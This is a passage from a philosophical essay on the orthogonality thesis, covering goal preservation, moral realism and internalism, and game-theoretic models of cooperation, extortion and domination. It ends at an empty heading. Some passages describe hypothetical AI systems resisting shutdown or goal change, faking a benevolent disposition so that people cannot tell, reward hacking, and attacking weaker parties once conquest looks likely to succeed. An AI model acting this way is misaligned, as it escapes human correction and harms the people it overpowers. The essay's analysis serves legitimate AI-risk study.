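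Häggström agrees that the machine could think about ethics. To compare two goals, however, it needs a standard, and the standard it has is its present goal. So when it considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead, it will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and it will usually find that it should stay as it is. (A moral realist may reply that moral truth could supply a different standard.)

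He describes one situation in which the paperclip maximizer would switch goals. A more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximizer adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offers to maintain a mountain-sized heap of paperclips if it agrees. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) also presents cases in which an agent's environment gives it a reason to change its goal. These cases refute the claim that every combination of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, but each combination might still be possible in some environment.

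The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent machine couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips had never been its real goal. The objection that this makes his position true by definition has some force. If every change of goal proves that the original goal was something else, then nothing a machine does could count against the claim that intelligent agents keep their goals. This doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that some possible machine would reflect and carry on making paperclips. But Häggström's answer doesn't help us predict what a particular machine will do when it reflects.

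### Possible minds and likely ones

We will never meet most of the minds that could exist, and those we do meet come from evolution or training, which may produce some combinations of intelligence and goals far more often than others. Bostrom accepts this. Because an intelligent alien would have evolved, he would not be surprised if it cared about food, injury and its offspring, or if a social one were loyal to its group and resented free-riders. He thinks an artificial mind need not care about any of these things.

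Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, explains why evolved minds have values. A living thing has to keep feeding and repairing itself or it dies. Natural selection has therefore given organisms internal preferences that steer them away from fatal mistakes. For example, an animal that spits out a bitter berry doesn't have to be poisoned to learn that it was dangerous.

If this is right, every intelligence that evolves will have values, but not because it is intelligent. Heylighen's examples include a plant that sends its roots deeper to find water. Survival, growth and reproduction don't always favour kindness. They explain why a bird feeds her chicks, but also why a young cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest.

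Heylighen makes a related argument about language models, which learn to continue text by training on enormous quantities of human writing. If the text begins "Killing innocent people is", the model will continue it with words that a person would plausibly have written, such as "morally wrong". The model learns values along with facts, and Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to it.

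He is probably right that training of this kind ties knowledge and values together in practice. But the values come from the people who wrote the texts, and a model trained on the literature of a cruel society would presumably learn cruelty just as well. He also thinks it highly unlikely that the training texts include plans for murder or theft, but this is hard to believe because the texts include crime novels. A model that predicts what decent people would write shows something closer to moral knowledge than to moral motivation.

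Armstrong distinguishes two ways in which real minds might have a narrower range of goals than possible minds. Designers might be unable to build minds with some kinds of goal, or all superintelligent machines might end up with the same few goals. He thinks the first is more plausible, because the second would require every designer who wanted a different outcome to fail despite their best efforts.

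### Minds that learn facts and goals together

The drowning example treated predictions and goals as separate parts of a mind. Some critics argue that real learning minds don't separate them this way. They think a mind's values tend to change as it becomes more intelligent, but that different minds don't all arrive at the same values. They call this view "obliqueness" because it places values at a slant to intelligence rather than at right angles to it.

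One reason is that we describe our goals in terms of what we think exists. A man whose deepest wish is to please the spirit of the river might learn that there is no such spirit. Hume would say that his desire goes away, as the desire for a fruit does when we learn that it tastes bad. But the man might start to care about the river itself, or about his neighbours who still believe in the spirit, or about nothing in particular. He can't use his old goal to choose among these, and he wouldn't have faced the choice if he had learned less.

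It is also difficult to separate a mind's beliefs from its desires. Suppose we see someone throw the rope to the drowning man. She may want to save him and believe that the rope works. But she would make the same choice if she wanted him to drown and believed, wrongly, that the rope had a 20% chance of saving him and running for help had a 90% chance. We could distinguish these explanations by telling her the true probabilities and watching what she did next, but that test becomes unreliable if learning facts can also change what she wants.

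In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky divides the thesis into a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that at least one possible agent design pursues paperclips. The strong claim is that such an agent needn't be twisted or inefficient, and that building it involves no difficulty beyond that of making paperclips. Obliqueness is mainly an objection to the strong claim.

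*emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis* quotes a critic who points to agents that learn to play Minecraft by receiving rewards. Rewarding an agent only when it beats the game fails in practice. It is much more likely to win if its designers reward it for exploring and finding new resources, even though they don't want those things for their own sake. For this kind of learner, some goals go with competence better than others, which counts against the strong claim. But exploring and gathering are morally neutral, and could be useful to kind and cruel agents alike.

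Heylighen also objects to treating the goal as separate from the rest of the mind. An agent that tried to calculate the value of every possible action would never finish. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000<sup>500</sup>, or 10<sup>2000</sup>, possible 500-word answers, far more than any computer could check. Real minds immediately notice what is relevant, and Heylighen argues that this requires many values spread throughout the mind. A machine whose only goal was making paperclips would lack these values, and he thinks it would be too inflexible to threaten anyone.

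He may be right about the paperclip machine. The calculation in the drowning example worked because the agent had only two options, and no real agent could consider all of its options that way. But a sense of what is relevant can serve bad ends as well as good ones. A con man notices at once which of his victim's remarks matter and ignores the rest. Cruel people can also have many other interests, so an argument against minds with a single goal doesn't rule them out.

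If the obliqueness critics are right, Bostrom's graph is misleading about minds that are still learning, because a mind's goals will often change as it becomes more intelligent. The critics don't claim that the goals will become kinder. Designers couldn't be sure that a machine would keep the goals they gave it as it learned more, whether those goals were kind or cruel.

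## Would a highly intelligent mind discover moral truths and act on them?

Many people who doubt the orthogonality thesis argue roughly that if some moral claims are true in the way that claims about planets are true, a mind that is very good at discovering truths should discover the moral ones as well.

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. (This is moral realism.)
2. Intelligence helps a mind find out what is true, including what is morally true.
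3. Whoever sincerely judges an act right is thereby moved, at least somewhat, to do it. (This is motivational internalism.)
4. So a highly intelligent mind will tend to be good.

The forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues in six steps that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral, which is a weaker claim than that they must be.

Other defenders compare morality with mathematics. They argue that a machine clever enough to take over the world would certainly know calculus, and that if it can learn abstract truths of that kind, it should be able to learn moral ones. They admit that we can imagine a genius who cares only about paperclips, but they don't think this is a reason to expect one, since nobody expects to build a genius who is brilliant about everything except evolution, even though we can imagine that too.

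A mathematician who starts from a false assumption will often reach a contradiction and so learn that something is wrong. It isn't obvious that a person with false moral beliefs would ever reach one, which weakens the comparison between mathematics and morality.

### Does moral judgement have to motivate?

The argument depends mostly on the claim that moral judgements motivate action. Without it, the argument shows at most that intelligent minds will have moral knowledge, which a con man can have and still cheat people. A footnote to the forum post concedes that the argument fails if moral beliefs have no general connection with motivation.

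Many specialists also reject this claim. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of philosophers working on the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, while 45% favoured its opposite, externalism. If the same people answered both questions, between about 7% and 41% of them favour both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which suggests that the true figure is not near the top of that range.

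Internalism also comes in weak forms that wouldn't support the conclusion. On one of them, a moral judgement motivates people only if they are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. On another, a moral judgement does motivate, but stronger desires can override the motive, as Bostrom suggested. For example, a paperclip machine with a faint desire not to harm people would build its factory on empty land if an inhabited site would yield the same number of paperclips, but it would clear the inhabited site if that yielded a few more.

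Dung therefore grants his opponents the strongest form of internalism, in which a sincere moral judgement always motivates, and argues that it still doesn't help them. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give sound advice but feel no inclination to do what she says people ought to do. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. Strong internalists usually accept that she could exist, but say she isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because by "wrong" she means "what other people call wrong". Similarly, a machine could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism would imply that the statement was insincere, but the machine would be just as dangerous.

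I think this exposes the main difficulty.

The more a philosopher requires of a genuine moral judgement, the less clear it is that intelligence alone will produce one. If a judgement requires caring about what is right, a mind could answer every moral question correctly without judging anything right or wrong. If it doesn't, intelligence may well produce moral judgements, but we can't infer from them what the mind will do.

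A defender can reply that the amoralist is missing something real. Someone born colour-blind might learn everything about wavelengths and still not know what red looks like, and the amoralist may similarly fail to grasp what is bad about cruelty. But colour-blindness doesn't stop people from planning crimes, so the defender also needs a reason to think that moral blindness would interfere more with planning.

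Even if a highly intelligent mind did discover the moral truth and act on it, we might not recognise it as kind, though it would be good by definition. One commenter on the forum post observes that if our present moral beliefs are wrong, the correct ones could look almost arbitrary to us.

### Socrates, Gewirth and Korsgaard

Some philosophers try to argue from reason to morality without a separate claim about motivation. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody knowingly chooses the worse of two options. People who seem to do so have miscalculated. Tonight's wine seems better than it is because it is close, just as a near object looks larger than a distant one. A person skilled at measuring pleasures and pains would correct for the distance.

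This account plausibly explains why some people drink enough to get a hangover, though a gambler who knows he is ruining himself is harder to explain. It also concerns only what is good for the person choosing, so a thief who measured perfectly would stop stealing only if stealing were bad for him. Socrates believed it was, but perfect measurement doesn't show that he was right.

Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), tried to show that anyone who acts at all must accept a moral principle or contradict himself. He called it the Principle of Generic Consistency. In outline:

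1. When I act, I act for some purpose that I consider worth pursuing.
2. I can't pursue any purpose without freedom and some basic well-being.
3. So I must regard my own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So I must claim a right to them, which means holding that other people ought not to interfere with them. Otherwise I would be accepting that others may take away what I have just said I must have.
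5. My ground for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
6. Other agents have purposes too, so I must grant them the same right.
7. I therefore contradict myself if I attack their freedom or well-being.

If this argument worked, a sufficiently logical mind would have to accept a moral rule regardless of what it wanted. The standard reply is that "I need my freedom" doesn't imply "you must respect it". A chess player needs her queen, and she can do everything possible to keep it without thinking that her opponent has any duty to spare it.

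Gewirth's defenders can answer that a chess player can live without her queen, whereas nobody can do anything without freedom. But one person's need, however great, doesn't by itself give someone else a reason to meet it. Two shipwrecked men may both need the only life jacket to survive, and neither has to believe that the other ought to give it up.

Critics can also say that the agent claims a right only from his own point of view, and that the claim isn't meant to bind anyone else. Generalising it then shows only that each agent must demand freedom from his own point of view, which is much less than Gewirth wanted. A tyrant can consistently admit that his victims have as much reason to resist him as he has to oppress them.

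Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), begins with our ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. To answer, we need reasons, and she thinks we get them from how we see ourselves, for example as a mother, a citizen or a friend. We need some such identity only because we are reflective creatures who can't act without reasons. So anyone who values anything must value their own reflective nature, which she calls our humanity. Korsgaard concludes that they must value it in other people too.

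The hard step is again the one from myself to others. Korsgaard argues that reasons are public, like the meanings of words. If you are tormenting me and I beg you to stop, you can't hear my words as mere noise, and she thinks that understanding me already involves treating my reasons as having some claim on you. But a torturer may understand the word "stop" perfectly well, and may be enjoying himself because he understands it.

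### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

In a 1999 reply to Korsgaard, Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who aims to maximise the suffering of others. This Caligula has no false beliefs about the world, his plans are consistent, and he chooses efficient means to carry them out.

Gewirth's argument doesn't work against Caligula if he claims no rights and employs guards instead. He also doesn't have to accept that other people's reasons are reasons for him. The philosopher Sharon Street, who also discusses Caligula, believes that what a person has reason to do ultimately depends on what that person values. She accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula would have no reason to stop, although everyone else would have excellent reasons to stop him.

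Derek Parfit disagreed. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays and would choose agony next Tuesday over mild discomfort next Wednesday. The man knows how bad the pain will be, that it will be his own, and that "Tuesday" is only a name on a calendar. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that our reasons come from facts about the things we might want, rather than from our wanting them. On this view, the man has a reason to avoid agony on any day because of what agony is like. Caligula likewise has a reason not to cause his victims pain, even though he doesn't care about it.

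We can also fault the man who ignores Tuesdays without accepting Parfit's view of reasons. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, retells Street's story of Hortense, a woman with the same indifference. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday arrives she will be horrified and cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. But on Tuesday she will remember the plan and try to defeat it. Petersen concludes from this conflict that her reasoning is incoherent.

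The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) points out that these changes of preference at midnight make it hard to tell whether we object to the man's indifference or to his conflict with himself. We could remove the conflict by imagining a man who feels the full pain on Tuesday but stands by his decision to book the operation. Most people would probably still think something was wrong with him.

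Caligula has no conflict of this kind either. He wants the same thing from one day to the next, and he can cooperate with his future selves for decades. He therefore passes a test of consistency that Hortense may fail. To say he is mistaken, we need something like Parfit's claim that suffering gives everybody a reason to prevent it.

That claim may well be true, but it creates a problem for the argument from intelligence to goodness, because Caligula's error, if he makes one, doesn't involve a contradiction or a failed prediction. Suppose a kind person and a cruel person each remove every inconsistency from their beliefs. They could end up with consistent but different values, and further reasoning would not necessarily lead them to agree. A moral realist can therefore believe that Caligula is wrong and that becoming more intelligent would never lead him to notice.

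### Could a general intelligence question its own goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear superintelligent machines use "intelligence" in two senses. When they predict that machines will escape human control, they mean general intelligence like ours, only greater, which is broader than the psychologists' *g*. But they mean instrumental intelligence when they say that intelligence is compatible with any goal. This is skill at achieving a goal, and it doesn't include examining the goal itself. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense of "intelligence", but don't think the two together show that superintelligence threatens humanity.

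Their main reason is that a generally intelligent agent can reconsider the goal of its task. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, but a general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved machine for playing the board game Go. People who fear such a machine expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and perhaps to consider robbing a bank to bribe its opponent. They don't expect it to think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that the machine could have the first kind of thought but not the second. Human beings reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised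 goals, so Müller and Cannon ask why a more intelligent agent would be unable to do the same.

The examples don't quite support the conclusion. The general gives up a battle because she still wants to win the war, and the adult loses on purpose because he wants the child to be happy. Both drop a lesser aim for a greater one they already had. To support Müller and Cannon fully, an example would have to show someone reasoning his way to a new final goal that served none of his old ones.

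Häggström adds that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent machine could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would stop it from believing so. The Go machine could likewise consider whether killing everyone has "negative utility". If "negative utility" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", and we stipulate that killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged, then the claim is false and a clever machine will reject it.

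A moral realist will object that the phrase doesn't mean that. Häggström takes the objection seriously and considers other meanings, such as a fall in the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine could then agree that killing everyone would have negative utility but carry on playing Go, just as an atheist can agree that working on Saturday breaks a commandment without seeing that as a reason not to work.

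### Why an agent might keep its goal

Dung replies to Müller and Cannon that the orthogonality thesis allows that a superintelligence could reason about morality and reconsider its goals. The machine might write better papers on ethics than any human. But, as Häggström also argued, its present goal will usually give it no reason to adopt a better one. In a summary of the paper, Dung compares the machine to a footballer who wants his team to win, and so has a reason not to let his loyalties change, because he might end up playing for the other side.

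Researchers call this goal preservation, and people sometimes practise it. A man bent on revenge may refuse to meet his enemy's children because he suspects that he would soften. But if he meets them by accident, he may soften anyway. Similarly, experience or further training might change an agent's goal even if the agent would never choose to change it.

The reply also assumes that a consideration can motivate an agent only by serving a goal the agent already has. This is close to Hume's view, and internalists reject it. Someone who thinks that seeing the wrongness of killing would itself motivate the machine won't be persuaded by the point that its old goal gives it no reason to act on what it sees. Dung needs his other argument, about the amoralist, to answer them.

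People do seem to change their final goals, as Müller and Cannon say. Dung offers two answers. The first is that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This doesn't fit well with how people usually talk about their goals, since hardly anyone would say that a nun and a banker ultimately want the same things. It also makes it hard to say what would count as changing a final goal.

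His other answer is that machines may differ from us. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system learns to increase a numerical reward they define. They can train a system to excel at getting almost any reward that doesn't come too rarely. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in endless circles, collecting points without pursuing the game's intended goal. Dung takes this as some evidence that goals and ability are independent in such systems. He leaves open whether developers could produce very broad abilities with just any reward, and whether his reasoning applies to systems trained in other ways. The agent that learned to value keys for their own sake further complicates the argument, because its goal was not simply the reward its designers had chosen.

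### Uncertain and unsettled goals

Goal preservation works only for an agent that has a definite goal and knows what it is. Bostrom has described a machine that has a fixed goal but doesn't know its content, because the goal is to realise whatever values someone has written in a sealed envelope. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) explains that such a machine could assign a probability to each set of values the envelope might contain, and act on the weighted average until it learns more.

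Suppose the machine thinks there is a 60% chance that the goal in the envelope is "make paperclips" and a 40% chance that it is "protect the villagers". It can demolish a village now to get iron. On a common scale, this is worth 10 if the goal is paperclips and −100 if the goal is protection, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34. Or it can open the envelope first, which lowers the value by 1, and demolish the village only if the goal is paperclips. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. Doing nothing is worth 0, so opening the envelope first is the best of the three options.

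Because the machine is unsure of its goal, it has a reason, by its own standards, to find out what it ought to aim at before it acts. A paperclip machine that was sure of its goal would have no such reason. But the uncertainty protects the villagers only until the envelope is opened. If the instruction inside is to make paperclips, the machine will then send in the bulldozers.

If a machine's goal is to do what is morally right, greater intelligence could make it morally better. If there are moral truths and the machine can find them, it would act on them whether or not internalism is true, because it wanted to do right before it began reasoning. Similarly, a woman who already wants to do right but isn't sure whether eating meat is wrong has good reason to think hard about it.

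Other agents have unsettled goals, meaning that nothing has yet determined exactly what they want. Petersen argues that even "maximise paperclips" is unsettled. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a paperclip counts if it is too small to hold paper, or if there is no paper left and nobody to use it. If paperclips must have a chance of being useful, the machine has some reason to leave people alive. Its designers couldn't settle all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to work out part of its own goal.

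Any standard the machine used to change its goal would look like its real goal, as in Häggström's answer to Lindenfors, and without a standard the change would be arbitrary. Petersen answers that overall coherence can serve as a standard without being a goal. When Scrooge comes to prefer good company to money, we could say that he always wanted happiness and has found a better means to it, but "happiness" is so vague that making it more precise is hardly different from choosing a new goal.

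This is a good description of how people change, and it explains why Dung's footballer is a poor model for a young man who doesn't yet know what he wants from life. But coherence need not lead to goodness, as Caligula shows. Petersen knows the example and doesn't rely on consistency alone. He argues that a coherent agent must expect to cooperate with its own future selves, and he hopes to build an ethics from this and other beliefs that any superintelligence would have. But a miser can be considerate towards his future self without being considerate towards anyone else. In his later paper, Petersen calls the comfort his argument provides "pretty cold".

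Unsettled goals can also change for bad reasons. Petersen warns of "thinkful wishing", in which an agent adjusts what it wants to suit what it can easily get, as we do when we decide that grapes out of reach are probably sour. Häggström notes that people are comparatively easy to influence because they are uncertain about their own goals. A young man looking for a purpose may join a charity or a gang, possibly depending on which he encounters first.

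### Three routes to benevolence

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways in which greater intelligence might lead a machine to treat people well. The machine might find that kindness benefits it, acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman doubt that any of these will make a highly intelligent machine benevolent unless its designers deliberately provide for it.

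Being kind benefits you when other people can watch you and reward or punish you. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, Lincoln Cannon (2010) reports and criticises a talk Fox gave on the same thesis. (He is not the Cannon who wrote with Müller.) According to Cannon, Fox argued that we may be unable to monitor or punish a superintelligence, and used our treatment of horses to show how limited benevolence is when it depends on reward and punishment. Cannon replies that the animal rights movement is gaining influence although animals can't reward or punish anyone. That is a fair point about people, but the campaigners seem to care about animals for the animals' sake, so it doesn't show that being kind to the powerless benefits the person who is kind.

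A lasting disposition might begin as a strategy. A trader who wants partners to trust him could train himself to be honest until he no longer considers cheating. A machine would gain from changing itself like this only if it needed our trust and we could tell a real change from a fake one. A machine much more powerful than us might not need our trust, and one much cleverer than us might be able to fake such a change without our noticing.

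The remaining possibility is that the machine values human welfare for its own sake. People sometimes start being kind for advantage and come to care about kindness itself. The usual reason for doubting that a powerful machine would do the same is goal preservation, the tendency to protect its existing goals from change. It is also unlikely to have started with a suitable goal by luck. In his talk, Fox argued that a machine with a simple goal might use up things that people value, and that most complex goals would also be incompatible with human welfare, because people can survive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of atoms.

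Lincoln Cannon objects that natural minds and even existing programs have competing goals, which adjust their behaviour to circumstances, and he doubts that a mind too rigid to do this would count as superintelligent. Müller and Cannon similarly argue that the formal model of intelligence Fox and Shulman use has no room for an agent that revises what it counts as a reward, so the model can't predict what a mind of a different design would do. Neither criticism gives a reason to expect the revised goals to be kind, and Lincoln Cannon agrees with Fox that designers should build benevolence in rather than wait for it to appear.

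## Does self-interest lead intelligent agents to cooperate or to dominate?

Even an agent that cares about nobody else may treat others well if it profits by doing so. Thomas Hobbes thought a sensible agent of this kind usually would. In *Leviathan* (1651) he argues with a character he calls the Foole, who says there is no such thing as justice. The Foole accepts that people make agreements and that breaking them is called injustice, but he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, since reason tells every man to seek his own good. He is thinking especially of prizes such as a kingdom, which are so large that the winner no longer has to worry about what other people think of him or can do to him.

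Hobbes replies that we should judge a decision by what the person could foresee, so a reckless choice is still foolish if it happens to succeed. He argues that nobody can survive alone where everyone is a potential enemy, so everyone needs allies. People will accept a known promise-breaker as an ally only by mistake, and a sensible man doesn't rely on other people's mistakes for his safety. A rebel who tries to seize a throne can't reasonably expect to succeed, and if he does, he teaches others to do the same to him.

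This is a good answer to a Foole who announces his policy, but a weaker one to a Foole who keeps quiet and cheats only when he is almost certain that nobody will find out. Hobbes can say that cheats are often wrong about this, but a very clever cheat may be wrong less often. Hobbes's answer also depends on people being roughly equal in power, which he believed they were because even the weakest man can kill the strongest by plotting secretly or joining with others. Someone who didn't need allies could ignore most of his argument.

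Immanuel Kant claimed in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that even a nation of devils could set up a state, provided they had understanding. Each devil wants laws that protect him but would secretly like to exempt himself from them. They need a constitution that sets their selfish aims against one another, so that in public they behave as if they had no bad intentions. For example, a devil who would rob his neighbours will still vote for a police force, because he doesn't want them to rob him.

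Kant's devils behave well without any moral motivation. He says a state like theirs can make a man a good citizen even if he isn't a good person. The devils need intelligence, because a stupid devil might not see why he should pay for the police. But the arrangement works only while the devils can check one another, and it isn't obvious how they could check the one who commands the police.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

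Game theorists study the Foole's question with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. *Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) sets out the usual notation. Each player receives R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, he receives T and the other receives S, where T > R > P > S.

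Suppose T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In a single game, a selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other player does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Two clever and selfish players will therefore get 1 point each, although they would have had 3 each if both had cooperated.

The calculation changes if they expect to meet again. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is high if the player is patient and another round is likely. Now suppose that both players cooperate until somebody defects, and that one defection ends cooperation for good. A player can compare two totals:

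Cooperating throughout: R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

Defecting now: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, δ has to be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. If δ is 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4, so a selfish player will defect.

This condition requires the players to predict that a gain today will lead to a larger loss later, and to plan accordingly, but it doesn't require them to like each other. Instrumental rationality therefore favours decent conduct in this situation.

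But the condition doesn't guarantee that selfish players will cooperate. Constant defection is stable too, because a player gains nothing by being the only one to cooperate. Cooperation can also break down if both players know which round is the last. They will defect in that round because they have no future cooperation to protect, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the beginning. People do cooperate much less in experiments with a fixed number of rounds, according to *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2014).

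### When one side is stronger

In the ordinary game, the two players can hurt each other equally. The Foole wanted a prize that would leave other people unable to hurt him. An example with invented numbers shows how such a prize changes the calculation.

With δ at 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 to each side. Suppose that the stronger side can instead try to seize everything. The attempt costs 10 whether or not it works. It yields 50 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If p is the probability of success, the attempt pays when

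50p − 10 > 30

which means that p must be greater than 0.8.

A selfish agent with a 70% chance of conquering its neighbours will keep the peace, and they may mistake it for a friend. If its chance rises to 85%, it will attack them, although its character hasn't changed. The attack is also wasteful. Cooperation would have given the two sides 60 in total, whereas a successful conqueror ends up with 40 after its losses in the attack. The agent attacks anyway because it cares only about its own share, and 40 is more than the 30 it would get by cooperating.

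The threshold of 0.8 depends on the numbers chosen. If the attempt used up 20, even certain success would be no better than cooperation. If cooperation were worth 45, seizing everything would never be the better choice. A more intelligent agent might plan a better attack and so be more likely to succeed, but it might also become a better trading partner and gain more from peace. If its neighbours became more intelligent too, they would be harder to conquer. So we can't tell whether a clever selfish agent will try to dominate others until we know how strong the others are and what it gains from dealing with them.

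A selfish ruler can have reason to dominate people without having reason to hurt them for its own sake. He may hurt them to get their property or to make his threats believable, but their suffering itself is worth nothing to him unless he happens to want it. If he doesn't, he has reason to avoid needless cruelty, because it takes effort and makes enemies.

### Extortion

A player can sometimes exploit a partner without being stronger. Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can force an unequal division of the gains. Game theorists had generally assumed that no simple strategy could do this.

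The extortioner cooperates with a probability that depends on what happened in the previous round. With the payoffs used above, for example, she could cooperate with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only she did, 7/26 after only her partner did, and 0 after both defected. These probabilities ensure that, in the long run, her average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as her partner's does.

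If her partner always cooperates, she averages about 3.73 points a round and he averages about 1.91. If he always defects, they average 1 point each. A partner who simply adjusts his behaviour to improve his own score will therefore learn to cooperate all the time, and she will take most of the benefit.

The victim of an extortionate strategy can do better than give in if he understands what the extortioner is doing. *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) quotes Press and Dyson's qualification that only a player with a "theory of mind about his opponent" can do this. The game then resembles an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A victim who sees that the extortioner also loses from constant defection can refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms. Intelligence may therefore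 help people resist extortionate strategies as well as invent them.

Extortion also does badly in most evolving populations, where strategies that score well become more common. The table gives the long-run average score of the strategy on the left against each of the others. Tit-for-tat means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move.

| | Against an extortioner | Against a constant cooperator | Against tit-for-tat |
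|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1 | 3.73 | 1 |
| Constant cooperator | 1.91 | 3 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A few extortioners among constant cooperators do very well, and their numbers grow. As they spread, they meet one another more often, and The Aperiodical, a mathematics news site, describes two such players ending up in constant defection. Once extortioners make up more than four-ninths of this population, they score less on average than the cooperators they exploit. In a population that plays tit-for-tat, extortioners do badly from the start, earning 1 point a round while the others earn 3 from each other.

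An extortioner never does worse than her partner in the long run. That is enough in a population of two, where her partner is her only rival. In a large population, a player who gets 1.1 points while her partner gets 1.03 still loses to players in pairs who get 3 points each. Later mathematical work found that selection among a very wide range of strategies tends to favour generous ones, which reward cooperation and punish defection only mildly.

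These models leave out some things that help real extortioners. A protection racketeer can burn down a shop, and the shopkeeper may not be able to move. The models suggest that extortion is a poor general policy among equals who can retaliate, but a gang that shopkeepers can't resist may prosper for a long time.

### Do more intelligent people cooperate more?

In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) tested whether intelligence helps people to cooperate when cooperation earns them more in the long run. Across all versions of the experiment, 792 University of Warwick students took part. They took a test of reasoning with visual patterns and returned two days later to play games for money. In the main comparison, students with higher scores played only with one another, and so did those with lower scores. The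 researchers didn't tell the students how the groups were formed.

Each student played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner for each one. Mutual cooperation earned each player 48, and mutual defection earned each 25. A lone defector got 50 and his partner got 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another. By the formula above, cooperation can be stable if δ is at least (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08, so the temptation to defect was small compared with what a player stood to lose.

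The two groups cooperated at similar rates at first. Proto and colleagues report that the rate then rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring group but stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring one. In the last five games, about 44% of the lower-scoring players seemed to follow a policy of always defecting, compared with about 4% of the higher-scoring players. This was a mistake even in the lower-scoring group, where a player who always defected could expect about 29 points a round, while one who cooperated as long as the partner did could expect about 36.

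Much of the difference came from what players did after a round in which both had cooperated. Lower-scoring players were more likely to defect in the next round, giving up a good arrangement for an extra 2 points. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. Higher-scoring players were, if anything, quicker to punish a partner who had defected.

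The higher-scoring players showed little sign of being kinder. When the researchers asked afterwards whether people had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, the two groups gave similar answers. In a different game, where abandoning a successful agreement brought no immediate gain, the groups kept to their agreements equally well. The higher-scoring players differed mainly in resisting short-term gains that would lead to larger losses later.

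They also cooperated much less when the chance of another round was only 50%. Cooperation was low in both groups, except in one higher-scoring session where it rose. The condition for stable cooperation still held, since 0.5 is far above the required 0.08, but cooperating first had become riskier. If the other players are a mixture of constant defectors and conditional cooperators, opening with cooperation gives the higher expected payoff in this game only when there are enough conditional cooperators. The necessary share is about 16% when the chance of another round is 75%, and about 38% when it is 50%. An intelligent player who expects to meet too many defectors may reasonably defect as well.

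Other sessions mixed students with high and low scores. The higher scorers cooperated more and at first earned more, but the two groups' earnings converged towards the end. Proto and colleagues take this to suggest that the more intelligent players weren't exploiting the others. The less intelligent players may even have benefited from playing with them, since cooperation was about 14 percentage points lower in sessions with only lower scorers than in mixed ones.

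An earlier analysis by Jones, described in the 2014 version of Proto and colleagues' study, also found more cooperation among students with higher test scores. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas at different universities, cooperation was 5% to 8% higher for every 100 points in the university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. Proto and colleagues note that students at those universities also differed in many other ways. Their own study used a better design, sorting students from one university by their test scores, but it still didn't change anyone's intelligence, and all the participants were fairly able. We can also learn little from it about domination, because players had no way to seize everything.

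### Knowing who is cleverer

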